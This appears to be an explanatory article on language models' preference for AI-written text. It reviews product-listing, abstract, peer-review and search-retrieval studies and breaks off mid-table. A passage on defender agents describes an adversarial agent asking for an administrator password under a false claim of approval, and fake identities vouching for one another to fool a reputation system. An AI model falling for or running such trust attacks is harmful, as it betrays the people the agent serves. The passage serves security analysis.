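# Language models' preference for AI-generated content and AI interlocutors

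## What is measured, and the terms needed

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now make many small choices for people, and in several experiments they have picked machine-written text more often than people do. For example, a shopper might ask an assistant to recommend one of two listings for the same electric kettle at the same price. The seller wrote one listing, and a language model wrote the other from the same list of features, so only the writing differs. If the assistant recommends the model's listing nine times in ten across a hundred different products, it is responding to something in the prose.

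*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with products, scientific papers and films, and its title gave the effect its name. AI–AI bias is how much more often language models choose machine-presented options than human judges do. "Preference" in this research means how often an option is chosen, and the measurements don't depend on whether anything inside a model resembles liking.

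### Where language models do the choosing

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. When asked to choose between two options, the model generates its answer as text, like all its other output, so its choice can depend on the wording and layout of the question as well as on the options.

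The role researchers have studied most is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that scores a text or picks the better of two. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots because human raters are slow and expensive. LLM judges can also grade essays or sort job applications.

Shopping assistants do something similar with goods. Some only suggest products, while a shopping agent takes instructions and also buys them. Meta and OpenAI are rolling out such agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), and Amazon is among the retailers that block them. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction. For now, then, a bias in these systems mostly affects which products people see recommended,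 and less often which products are bought.

An agent, in the more general sense, is a software system that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions toward a goal that a person has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute study that the Australian government commissioned, gives roughly this definition. Agents increasingly deal with the agents of customers, suppliers and strangers. Much of what an agent reads therefore comes from another model, and it often includes a request, such as to pay an invoice, share a file or approve a change.

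A defender agent is an AI agent whose task is to protect human interests, for example by reviewing other agents' work or requests. An adversarial agent tries to get another agent to act against its principals, the people or organizations that agent works for.

Code review is the closest existing large-scale example of this arrangement. Programmers submit changes to shared software as "pull requests", which a reviewer should check before they are accepted. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub that were both written and reviewed by AI agents, about 9% of all the agent-written ones it could identify. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked only at projects with some following. Most AI-written pull requests in those projects got no review,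 and AI agents were the only reviewers for 58.77% of those that did. These tools are meant to find bugs and untidy code, not sabotage, but a model guarding against sabotage would also read another model's work and decide whether to let it through.

### Win share and the human baseline

In these experiments, the selector is the model that makes the choice, and the generator is the model that wrote the AI-generated text. The same model can be both.

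The basic quantity is the win share, the fraction of valid choices that go to the machine-written option:

win share = machine wins ÷ (machine wins + human wins)

Selectors sometimes decline to choose, or give an answer that names neither option, and experimenters usually drop these invalid answers before calculating the win share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-examined the stored runs of Laurito and colleagues. When the older model GPT-3.5 chose between film summaries, three runs of the same test produced 22, 94 and 142 unusable answers out of 500, with win shares of 54%, 66% and 70% respectively. Most other combinations of selector and text type varied far less between runs, but a win share from a selector that often fails to answer deserves some suspicion.

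It is tempting to call any win share above 50% a bias. Suppose, though, that people read the same pairs, without knowing who wrote what, and choose the machine text 60% of the time, while models choose it 61% of the time. The machine text may simply be better: clearer, perhaps, or more complete. Both groups of readers noticed, and the models have shown no special weakness for it. The quantity of interest is the difference:

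AI–AI bias = models' win share − people's win share

The difference here is one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If two groups with identical tastes each made 500 independent choices, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three points. Laurito and colleagues found a similarly small difference for film summaries written by GPT-3.5: people chose the machine version 57% of the time, and models chose it 56% of the time.

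The reverse can also happen. If people choose the machine text 30% of the time and models choose it 45% of the time, the models still choose the human text more than half the time, but they choose the machine text 15 percentage points more often than people do.

The human baseline is the win share when people make the choices under these blind conditions. The conditions must be blind because readers who know that a machine wrote something may react to that fact instead of to the text. An outside comparison is needed because most of these choices have no correct answer. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a study of shopping agents, notes that shopping has "no single 'right' product".

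Laurito and colleagues use people as the baseline because, they argue, if good prose is a legitimate reason to choose a product, it should work on human readers too. The human baseline then sets a plausible upper limit on how much of the win share comes from real quality. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A model might respond to a useful detail that a hurried person skips. People might also mark machine prose down because its mannerisms irritate them, in which case part of the gap would come from the people. Laurito and colleagues accept that their design cannot fully exclude real signals of quality in the style. Subtracting the human baseline gives the gap between two sets of readers, and calling that gap the models' mistake requires a further argument.

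A preference for longer text can also be mistaken for a preference for AI-generated text. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had models judge pairs of news summaries, and the longer one won 74% of the decided pairs. When they held all the summaries to a fixed length budget, the longer one won only 57%. Models tend to write long texts when given no limit. In the experiments of Laurito and colleagues, model-written abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones until the prompt set a limit. A comparison that ignores length may therefore measure little besides a preference for longer text.

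### Position bias

Position bias is a selector's tendency to favor the first or the second option regardless of its content or author. In the length-controlled test by Zarei and colleagues, judges had to choose between two summaries, and swapping their order reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

Position bias can favor either the first or the second option. Zarei and colleagues found that judges mostly favored whichever summary was next to the source article, so moving the article could shift their preference from the first summary to the second. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical analysis of human and machine judging, reports a more extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave verdicts that depended on order or were otherwise inconsistent on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first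 in both orders for only one.

People do this too, but much less. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave human shoppers and AI agents the same pairs of products. The order of the products shifted people's choices by about 4 percentage points. Order, price, ratings and sales cues shifted the agents' choices by varying amounts, the largest more than 90 points.

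The standard remedy is to show every pair twice, once in each order. If the selector picks the same text both times, it is choosing by content. If it picks the same slot both times, it is choosing by position, and each text gets one win. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, selectors chose by position on 8% to 84% of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

Running both orders stops the habit from favoring either author, but it does not remove the habit from the result. Let *p* be the share of items that position decides, and *c* the machine text's win share among the remaining items, where content decides. Then

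observed win share = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × *c*

In an example from Laurito and colleagues that fits this formula, a selector takes the first option 80% of the time and chooses the machine text nine times in ten in the other 20% of cases. The observed win share is 0.40 + 0.18, or 58%, which makes a strong preference look weak.

They present this as a reason to think their results understate the bias, which is right where people choose the machine text more than half the time. Where people choose it less than half the time, the results can overstate the bias. Suppose the human baseline is 35%. A selector that always takes the first option will score 50% over both orders, and subtracting the baseline will give it an apparent bias of 15 points. So it helps to know the win share among content-decided items as well as the overall figure, particularly when the baseline is low.

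### Four things "preferring AI" can mean

All of this measures one kind of preference, which is for machine style when the author is unknown. The selector in the kettle case is given two texts and no names. It need not represent the author, since some regularity in the wording may be enough to determine its choice. Laurito and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which machine prose improves a model's estimate of whatever the prose describes. In their abstract, they also conclude that assistants will implicitly favor AI agents over ordinary people as trade partners. That may be true, but it is an inference, because the selectors in the experiments chose between descriptions and never interacted with a partner.

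A model might instead favor its own text, or text from its own family (models that share a developer, base weights or training data). A high win share cannot establish this, because if GPT-4 often picks listings that GPT-4 wrote, other models may pick those listings just as often. Testing for self-preference requires comparing how often GPT-4 and other selectors pick those listings, after adjusting for how often each selector picks machine text in general. Żatuchin applied this test to the data of Laurito and colleagues and found a large preference shared across models, but any additional preference for a model's own text was too small to detect.

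Favoring text labeled as AI-written is a separate preference. An authorship label is an explicit statement, true or false, of who wrote a text. To measure its effect, an experimenter changes only the label and keeps the text fixed, so differences in style can't explain the result. The effects of style and label could oppose each other. For example, a judge might favor machine prose when it is unlabeled but mark down any text labeled "written by AI". The label's effect therefore can't be predicted from the judge's win share on unlabeled text alone.

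Trusting or obeying an AI interlocutor is different from preferring AI-written text, because the other model is making claims and trying to get something done. For example, a defender agent might receive a message from an unfamiliar agent that asks for an administrator password and says the security team has already approved the request. The test is whether the defender believes the claim and hands over the password, and whether it would have done the same for a person who sent the same words. The defender could refuse a message written in the prose that wins listing comparisons, or comply with a clumsy one because the sender looks like a legitimate part of the system. Gradient Institute describes a roughly similar attack that doesn't depend on a preference for any style of prose. A malicious agent registers several identities that vouch for one another, until a reputation system passes a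 false signal of trust to the agent doing the vetting.

Evidence for one of these preferences is therefore not evidence for another. A selector's 90% win share for AI-written kettle listings doesn't show whether it would reveal a password more readily to an AI than to a person. If machine prose raises a model's opinion of a product, it might also raise its opinion of a request, but that has to be tested with requests. The security question is whether an adversarial agent can win over a defender agent more easily than a person could. That depends on trust and obedience, but most measurements so far are about style.

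## Choosing between human and machine descriptions

Researchers who study discrimination in hiring sometimes send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In a 2007 experiment, Swedish employers received identical letters under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names, and any difference in their responses pointed to discrimination. Laurito and colleagues adapted this design to language models, with writing style taking the place of the applicant's name. The models had to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, with neither author named.

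### Matching the descriptions

The human texts were 109 product listings from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Żatuchin found in the 2026 re-analysis that the stored runs contain only 93 of the papers. Five models each wrote their own version of every item: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The same five then acted as selectors, each judging its own text and text by the other four.

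A fair comparison requires the human and machine versions to describe the same thing. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a structured list of features, leaving out the sales talk. The generator then wrote an advertisement from the product's title and this list. It was not given the listing itself, so it did not have the seller's phrasing, and it had few facts that the seller had not supplied.

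The prompt also told the generator to make the product attractive to buyers, which might have given it an edge over more sober human sellers. Early machine descriptions had sounded overstated beside the human ones, so the 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues tested a plainer prompt that left out the title and the request to attract buyers. This made little difference to how often most selectors chose GPT-4's listings. The rate went from 88% to 87% with GPT-4 as the selector and from 95% to 96% with Mixtral, although it fell from 89% to 79% with Llama 3 70B. The rate for GPT-3.5's listings fell by between 4 and 10 percentage points with seven of the eight selectors. Promotional language seems to explain part of the appeal of GPT-3.5's listings, but not much of the appeal of GPT-4's.

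For the abstracts, the generator read the whole paper except its abstract, and kept only roughly to the word limit in its prompt.

The film summaries are the least controlled of the three. The generator received only a title and a year, so it had to recall the plot from its training data. A machine summary could omit a subplot or get the ending wrong, and a selector might respond to that difference instead of the prose. Laurito and colleagues describe their paired texts as equivalent in content, which fits the products better than the films.

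### Asking for a choice

The selection prompts imitate requests that a user might make of an assistant. For products, the selector had to recommend one of two items to a client who wanted a decision even if the two were more or less functionally identical. For papers, it had to choose which of two to include in a literature review with room for only one. For films, it had to recommend one to buy. Each prompt asks for a judgment of the item, not the writing. Picking the better-written listing would be right if the user had asked for that, but good prose is a poor reason to recommend one of two identical products.

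A selector choosing between identical kettles has little except the prose to go on, so the experiment measures what breaks a tie. It can't show how much cheaper or better a product would have to be for the selector to choose it despite a less appealing description.

The selector saw every pair twice, once in each order. It first replied in ordinary prose, as a chatbot would. In a separate query, Laurito and colleagues then supplied that reply and asked for the identification number of the chosen item, or a blank if the reply made no clear choice. They counted blanks as invalid, tolerated invalid rates of up to about 30%, and revised their prompts when a rate went above half. GPT-3.5 made no clear choice in 44 of 220 product trials, while Llama and Qwen always chose. In the preprint, they dropped several small models that failed more than 80% of the time.

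Discarding the invalid answers is reasonable but not quite neutral, because noting that both listings describe the same product and declining to pick is arguably the most sensible answer available.

### The gap between models and people

Laurito and colleagues collected human choices only for text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so AI–AI bias can be calculated for just those two of the five generators. The models' figures below are averages over the selectors.

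| Generator | Text | Models' win share | People's win share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

People and models favored different versions only for products. People preferred the human listing to GPT-4's by almost two to one, while the models preferred GPT-4's by about eight to one. Both groups leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, the models more strongly. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap between people and models.

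GPT-3.5's product listings show why the human baseline matters. The models chose these listings 66% of the time, which Laurito and colleagues describe as only a slight preference, but people chose them just 29% of the time. That 37-point gap is more than twice the gap for GPT-4's abstracts, even though the models chose those abstracts far more often.

Position bias probably makes some of the models' figures too low. Laurito and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a habit of taking the first option turns a 90% preference into a 58% win share, and their own data contain something close to it. Llama 3.1 70B took the first option in 161 of its 220 product trials, which presented 110 pairs in both orders. If it had chosen by content in every pair, it would have taken the first option exactly 110 times. The excess of 51 means that it chose by position in at least 51 pairs. Each of those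 pairs gives one win to the human text and one to the machine text, so the machine text could have won at most 169 of the 220 trials, or 77%.

According to Żatuchin, 77% is also the lowest win share that any of the five selectors gave to GPT-4's listings. If both figures come from the same run, Llama chose GPT-4's listing in practically every pair that it decided on content rather than position, so the share could hardly have been higher. Llama may look the least biased toward GPT-4's listings simply because it has the strongest habit of picking whichever listing comes first.

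### Thirteen research assistants

The human data are much more limited than the machine data. They come from 13 research assistants, with six working on each type of text. Laurito and colleagues, who recruited the assistants through an online job board, call this part of the study preliminary and its findings "not definitive".

In the preprint, the assistants made between 214 and 322 choices for each combination of generator and text type. These choices are not independent, because one assistant who strongly dislikes advertising prose might supply a sixth of the data. If they were independent, the margin of error on each human win share would be roughly six points either way. Suppose instead that assistants' personal win shares typically differ from the average by 15 points. The mean of six assistants' shares then has a standard error of 15/√6, or about 6 points, so the figure for a larger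 group could easily be 12 points higher or lower. An error of that size would not explain the gaps of 37 and 53 points for products, but it might explain the gaps for papers and films, which are 17 points or less.

The human baseline, the share of comparisons in which people chose GPT-4's product listings, rose from 28% in the preprint to 36% in the published article.

A smaller problem is that the human and model figures treat ties differently. The human assistants could say that they had no preference, while the prompts told the models to pick one. For GPT-3.5's listings, the preprint reports that the assistants chose the machine text 94 times, the human text 185 times and neither 42 times. It gives the machine text's win share among the assistants as 29%, which counts the ties in the total. The models' win shares leave out trials without a choice. Calculated that way, the human figure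 would be 94 out of 279, or 34%. The change is larger for abstracts, from 46% to 53% for GPT-3.5's and from 60% to 65% for GPT-4's.

The published figure for GPT-3.5's listings is still 29%, so ties are probably counted the same way there. Correcting for them would reduce the 37-point gap by about five points, which hardly matters. But if ties are also counted this way in the published figures for abstracts, the correction could remove more than half of GPT-3.5's 11-point gap.

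The assistants also weren't shoppers spending their own money or scientists compiling a literature review, which is a particular problem for the abstracts. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues concluded that the product experiment showed discrimination but called the paper experiment inconclusive, since models might just be better than scientists at writing abstracts. They also noted that an abstract is a sample of its paper's style, so it can be legitimate to judge the paper partly by its abstract's prose. The published article treats all three experiments as evidence of bias. The preprint's more cautious reading of the abstracts seems closer to what six assistants can support, though the product result is much harder to explain without bias.

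### Yu's letter and the reply

In *Reply to Yu et al.*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) respond to a letter about the study. The reply appeared in September 2025 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had also published the study. They begin with what they see as a possible misunderstanding about the human texts. They describe the listings and abstracts as typically the work of experts, because online sellers often hire professional copywriters and academics put a lot of effort into their abstracts. Volunteers write Wikipedia, but many other sites reuse its text, so it is a sensible alternative to a machine summary.

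Sellers often hire professionals to write their listings, which partly answers the worry that the models were competing with careless amateurs. But this does not establish that professionals wrote these 109 listings, and the original article says their authors came from the e-commerce site's "user-base".

The reply then considers the idea that models write effectively and other models recognize this. It answers that effectiveness depends on the audience. If "effective" means effective with people, the research assistants should have chosen the machine text as often as the models did, and they didn't. If it means effective with AI agents, then calling the text effective just restates the result, and the people who lose out are no better off. This argument is convincing for products, where people preferred the human listings. For the other texts, it depends on differences between the assistants'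 and the models' choices that six assistants per dataset are barely enough to establish.

The experiment doesn't require that the selector detect what kind of author wrote a text and favor its own kind, although the comparison with hiring discrimination suggests that it does. Kulveit and colleagues say that they mostly find "identity" a useful frame for understanding the design and its implications. They also offer another description, in which selectors react to "stylistic regularities" of AI prose and a halo effect carries over to the product. They argue that on either account the selector treats style as evidence about the product, and human writers suffer the same harm.

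They are right about the harm, which includes the risk that people will have to pay for AI writing help just to be considered. But the two accounts lead to different predictions about what a selector will do next. If a selector favors authors it has identified as AI, it will favor a person who imitates machine style well enough to fool it, and also a machine that says it is an AI in plain prose. If the selector responds only to style, saying so should have no effect.

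Laurito and colleagues also suggest that some of the apparent preference for AI text could be social prejudice rather than solidarity among machines. Human texts sometimes carry traces of the writer's class, nationality or race, and models may rate such texts lower, as people do. Machine prose mostly lacks these traces. The researchers think the effect is probably a mixture of this prejudice and a reaction to machine prose itself, but their data can't separate the two.

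Their experiments didn't test whether the selectors could tell who had written each description. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that newer models can identify a human or AI author from a single text. This makes the identity account more plausible for current systems than it was for GPT-3.5, but models that can recognize authors don't necessarily use that ability when someone asks which product to buy.

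### Human readers who prefer machine prose

People sometimes rate machine writing above human writing, although the research assistants favored human product listings. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, of Villanova University, had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT, according to the press account *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*. On average, readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher in quality and found them more absorbing.

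The readers had been told, sometimes falsely, who wrote their story. They gave better ratings to stories labelled as human-written, whoever had written them. The preprint *Bot or not* describes two further experiments in which 905 adults read stories by humans and by AI and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Weisberg's explanation, in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), is that people assume creative writing needs lived experience and emotional understanding, and so underestimate what AI can do.

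Six stories is a small sample, however many people read them, and three other human stories might have done better. But readers in other blind tests also favored AI stories. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by established fantasy writers and some by AI. The 964 people who voted rated the AI stories higher on average, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the major twentieth-century Italian novelist Alberto Moravia, and found a modest preference for ChatGPT.

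*A moral Turing test* (2026), however, asked people to evaluate justifications of moral and other choices and found no overall preference between those by humans and those by language models.

These results can't be added to Laurito and colleagues' table, because a higher average rating for one group of stories doesn't convert into a win share. People also read stories for their own sake but read listings to learn about a product, and they may enjoy polish in fiction that they distrust in an advertisement. The research does show, however, that the human baseline depends on the kind of text, the model that wrote it and the people who read it.

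A bias defined as the gap between models' choices and people's can change even when the models doing the choosing stay the same. Suppose a newer generator writes listings that people choose 60% of the time, while the selecting models still choose the machine version 89% of the time. The bias falls from 53 points to 29, but the human seller loses just as many recommendations as before. If people also chose the machine version 89% of the time, the bias would be zero and the seller would be no better off.

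A gap of zero also doesn't mean that the models are choosing well. Laurito and colleagues use the phrase "AI charisma" for an appeal that machine prose might have for everyone, including people. If fluent writing persuades both shoppers and their AI assistants that a mediocre kettle is a good one, both make the same mistake, and subtracting one preference rate from the other hides it. The gap measures how far models depart from human taste, which is useful to know about an assistant that acts for a person. The raw win share is the better guide to how human writers will fare. Testing whether the selector chose the better product would require items that differ in quality.

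### The report that AI prefers human literature

The headline of a November 2026 newsletter by the literary scholar Johannes Franzen, *KI bevorzugt menschengeschrieben Literatur* ("AI prefers human-written literature"), seems to contradict all this. Franzen (2026) announces a new study but doesn't name it in the headline or subtitle. Two published studies have titles that fit.

*Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) is, according to its subtitle, an evaluation of authorship bias, which ordinarily means a reaction to who supposedly wrote a text. In *Posthumane Literatur und KI*, Salgaro (2026) summarizes the finding as models attributing lower literary quality to AI-generated works than to human ones, and takes this as a sign that models reproduce human assumptions about creative authorship. Such assumptions can affect a model's judgment only if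 it has been told, or has guessed, who the author is.

In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial anecdote in many styles, and had models judge human and AI versions. The models showed a bias of 34.3 percentage points toward text attributed to a human.

Haverals and Martin measured how models respond to information about the author. If either study is the one behind Franzen's headline, the headline describes a reaction to the stated author, and models may still prefer machine style when no author is named.

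### Newer models, and models as peer reviewers

The five models in the main experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and Żatuchin's re-analysis of the same runs does not cover later ones. The preprint also tested three sizes of one older model family, Qwen1.5, which provides limited evidence on whether the preference depends on capability. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), chose GPT-4's product listings 53% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter version chose them 84% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version 83%. A very small model seems to lack the preference, or the ability to act on it consistently, but beyond a certain size, bigger models show no sign of being more biased. This pattern may not hold for the models of 2026.

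The best recent evidence comes from peer review, in which experts score research papers before a conference or journal accepts them. Language models now do much of this reviewing, with or without permission. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that about 21% were almost entirely AI-generated, although the conference forbids this. In a comparison of 9,000 reviews of each kind, the average score was 4.43 in machine reviews and 4.13 in human ones. The machine reviews also named different strengths and weaknesses from the human ones.

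Higher scores alone are not AI–AI bias, because a reviewer that is generous to everyone favors no one. The generosity also varies a lot between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution", and found them in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, in 16 of 50 by a GPT model and in 44 of 192 by people. To detect favoritism, an experimenter has to compare how generous the machine is to two kinds of paper:

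kindness to a paper = machine reviewer's rating − human reviewers' rating

favoritism = average kindness to AI-assisted papers − average kindness to human-written papers

This is the same idea as subtracting the human baseline from a win share, applied to scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) made the calculation with 60 AI-assisted and 480 human-written papers from ICLR 2025. Machine reviewers gave both groups higher scores than human reviewers did, but the difference was not significantly larger for the AI-assisted papers. This is the clearest negative result for models as reviewers, but it is not strong, because a small effect could easily go undetected with only 60 AI-assisted papers, and researchers who used a model to help with the writing may have kept much of their own prose.

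*LLM-REVal* (2025) compared papers written entirely by language models with matched human papers. All three models it used as reviewers gave the machine papers higher scores and accepted them more often. As a check, 13 people with graduate training in computer science read the 15 pairs in which the machine paper had the largest lead, without knowing who had written which paper. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

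The human check includes only 30 judgments, of which 17 favored the human paper, 10 favored the machine paper and 3 were ties. If the judges had chosen between the papers at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. The pairs were also selected for their extreme scores, which tend to contain the largest errors, so people would probably have agreed with the models more often on a random sample. The higher scores for machine papers are good evidence that the machine reviewers favor such papers, but the human check is weaker evidence that people don't.

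The two studies may not conflict. A paper that a model wrote entirely contains far more machine prose than one that a model only polished, so a reviewer that reacts to such prose would react more strongly to the first. But a fully machine-written paper also differs in its ideas and experiments, so *LLM-REVal* can't attribute the whole difference in scores to the writing. *Style over Substance?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the writing, because it had models rewrite papers while preserving their research content. The rewrites affected the outcomes of machine reviews, so wording alone can influence a model's judgment of the research.

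## Why machine-written text appeals to language models

Laurito and colleagues found that models choose machine-written product listings far more often than people do, but their experiments don't show why. Researchers have suggested several causes, and more than one could contribute. Machine text may be easier for a model to predict, or training may have led models to favor its style. The text may be better written, or it may lack clues to the writer's social background that would count against a human author. Its polish may also lead a model to rate whatever it describes more highly.

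The strongest evidence comes from search systems, because researchers have retrained them and measured how the preference changed. The evidence about chatbots is mostly correlational, and the ideas about social background and polish are still conjecture.

### Familiar text

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one measure of how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of *n* words (strictly, word fragments called tokens) with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

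perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

Suppose a model reads "This kettle boils fast" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25. The sum of the natural logarithms is −5.55, so the perplexity is exp(5.55 ÷ 4), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Replacing "fast" with "apace", to which the model gives a probability of only 0.001, raises the perplexity to about 16 but barely changes the meaning.

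Models mostly write by picking words they rate as likely, so their text tends to have low perplexity for the model that wrote it, and often for other models too, presumably because they learned from similar text. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had chatbots rewrite human passages. The rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals when measured with BERT, an older Google language model. If models favor text that is predictable to them, that would explain why Żatuchin found a preference shared across models, rather than each model favoring only its own writing.

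Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether LLM judges favor answers with lower perplexity more strongly than people do. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They had LLM judges choose between the same answers and sorted the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity for the judge. People voted somewhat more often for the less perplexing answer, but the preference was stronger in four of the six models whose perplexity could be calculated, all except two weak early models, Dolly and StableLM. It was also stronger in models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 series, which were tested later.

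Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For the same four models, an answer with a given perplexity advantage won about equally often whether the judge or another model had written it. The judges seemed to prefer familiar text regardless of which model wrote it.

This is suggestive, but chatbots wrote both answers in every pair, so the result shows only that judges favor the more predictable of two machine texts. Extending it to human text is an inference. Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, the two models for which Laurito and colleagues had a human baseline. Predictable answers may also share another feature that judges like, such as a conventional layout.

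In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. Answers were more predictable to judges from the same family, with an average perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for judges from another family. Each family's judges gave extra support to their own family's answers, and adjusting for predictability reduced this measured favoritism by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability caused 61% of the favoritism, since something else could make an answer both predictable and appealing. They write that a direct test would change how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed.

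Predictability can't fully explain judges' choices. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference for it. Correlations of that size account for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Judges also leaned toward English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

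### Source bias in search

Search systems are a simpler place to look for causes. A dense retriever is a neural network that turns each query and each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It scores a passage by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the products, then ranks the passages by score.

Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, where the first two represent the topic and the third represents how polished the writing is. A query has the vector (2, 1, 1) and a human passage has (3, 1, 0), so the passage scores 6 + 1 + 0 = 7. A machine rewrite with the same content but more polish has (3, 1, 2) and scores 6 + 1 + 2 = 9. The rewrite ranks higher even though it answers the query no better. Real vectors have no single number for polish, but the same thing can happen when a combination of numbers represents it.

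Dai and colleagues named this kind of preference source bias. They took two collections of human text, one of scientific abstracts (SciFact) and one of Wikipedia passages (NQ320K), and asked Llama 2 to rewrite every passage. They repeated the test on the abstracts with ChatGPT. Retrievers then searched the human and machine versions together. To compare the rankings, Dai and colleagues calculated a ranking score for each source, and then the relative difference:

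relative difference = (human score − machine score) ÷ average of the two scores × 100%

A negative value means machine text ranks higher. In the abstracts test, for example, the retriever ANCE put a relevant human passage first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant machine passage first for 24.7%. The gap of 9.4 points is 47% of their average, so the relative difference is −47%. All four dense retrievers ranked machine text higher in both collections. monoT5, a second-stage model that reorders search results, reached −67% on the abstracts.

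Older search methods that count shared words mostly favored the human text or showed little preference. Dai and colleagues suggest this is partly because people also wrote the queries.

The rewrites didn't seem better than the originals. Dai and colleagues, joined by some coworkers, compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was the rewrite. By majority vote, they judged the two versions equally good in 86% of the abstract pairs and 90% of the Wikipedia pairs. Independent raters would have been preferable, but this is still evidence that the retrievers were responding to something other than quality. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) reports that image search also ranks AI-generated images higher, and later research found the same for video.

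In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed that retrievers treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. They tested this by having Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable rewrites, and the retriever ANCE gave those rewrites higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets.

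This comes close to the direct test that Awuni and colleagues describe, because one model wrote all the rewrites and human raters found few differences in quality between them. However, each point in the correlation is an average over many passages, and averaging can make a weak tendency look strong. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across individual passages. Even a weak tendency can still affect a ranking when two passages have the same content and their scores differ only slightly.

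Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of perplexity statistically, for six retrievers on three datasets. Ten of the 18 estimates were negative and statistically significant, meaning that lower perplexity went with a higher score. In effect, the method divides the difference in score between the machine and human versions by their difference in perplexity. This isolates the effect of perplexity only if machine and human text differ in no other way that affects the score. If retrievers were responding to word choice instead, the method would still attribute the result to perplexity, so the temperature experiment is better evidence.

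Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the effect. Many retrievers start as models like BERT, which learn to fill in missing words before they learn to score relevance. Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that the changes to a passage's vector that make its words easier to predict also raise its relevance score. A retriever that models language better should therefore rank passages more accurately but also have a stronger source bias.

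### What retrievers learn from their training data

If source bias came mainly from learning to predict words, retrievers should have it before they are trained on relevance. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested four retrievers that had learned from text without human relevance labels, before and after training on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of search queries with passages that people had labeled as relevant. The table gives the relative difference for the top search result, and negative numbers again mean that machine text ranks higher.

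| Retriever | Test collection | Before MS MARCO | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Abstracts | +19.9% | −25.5% |
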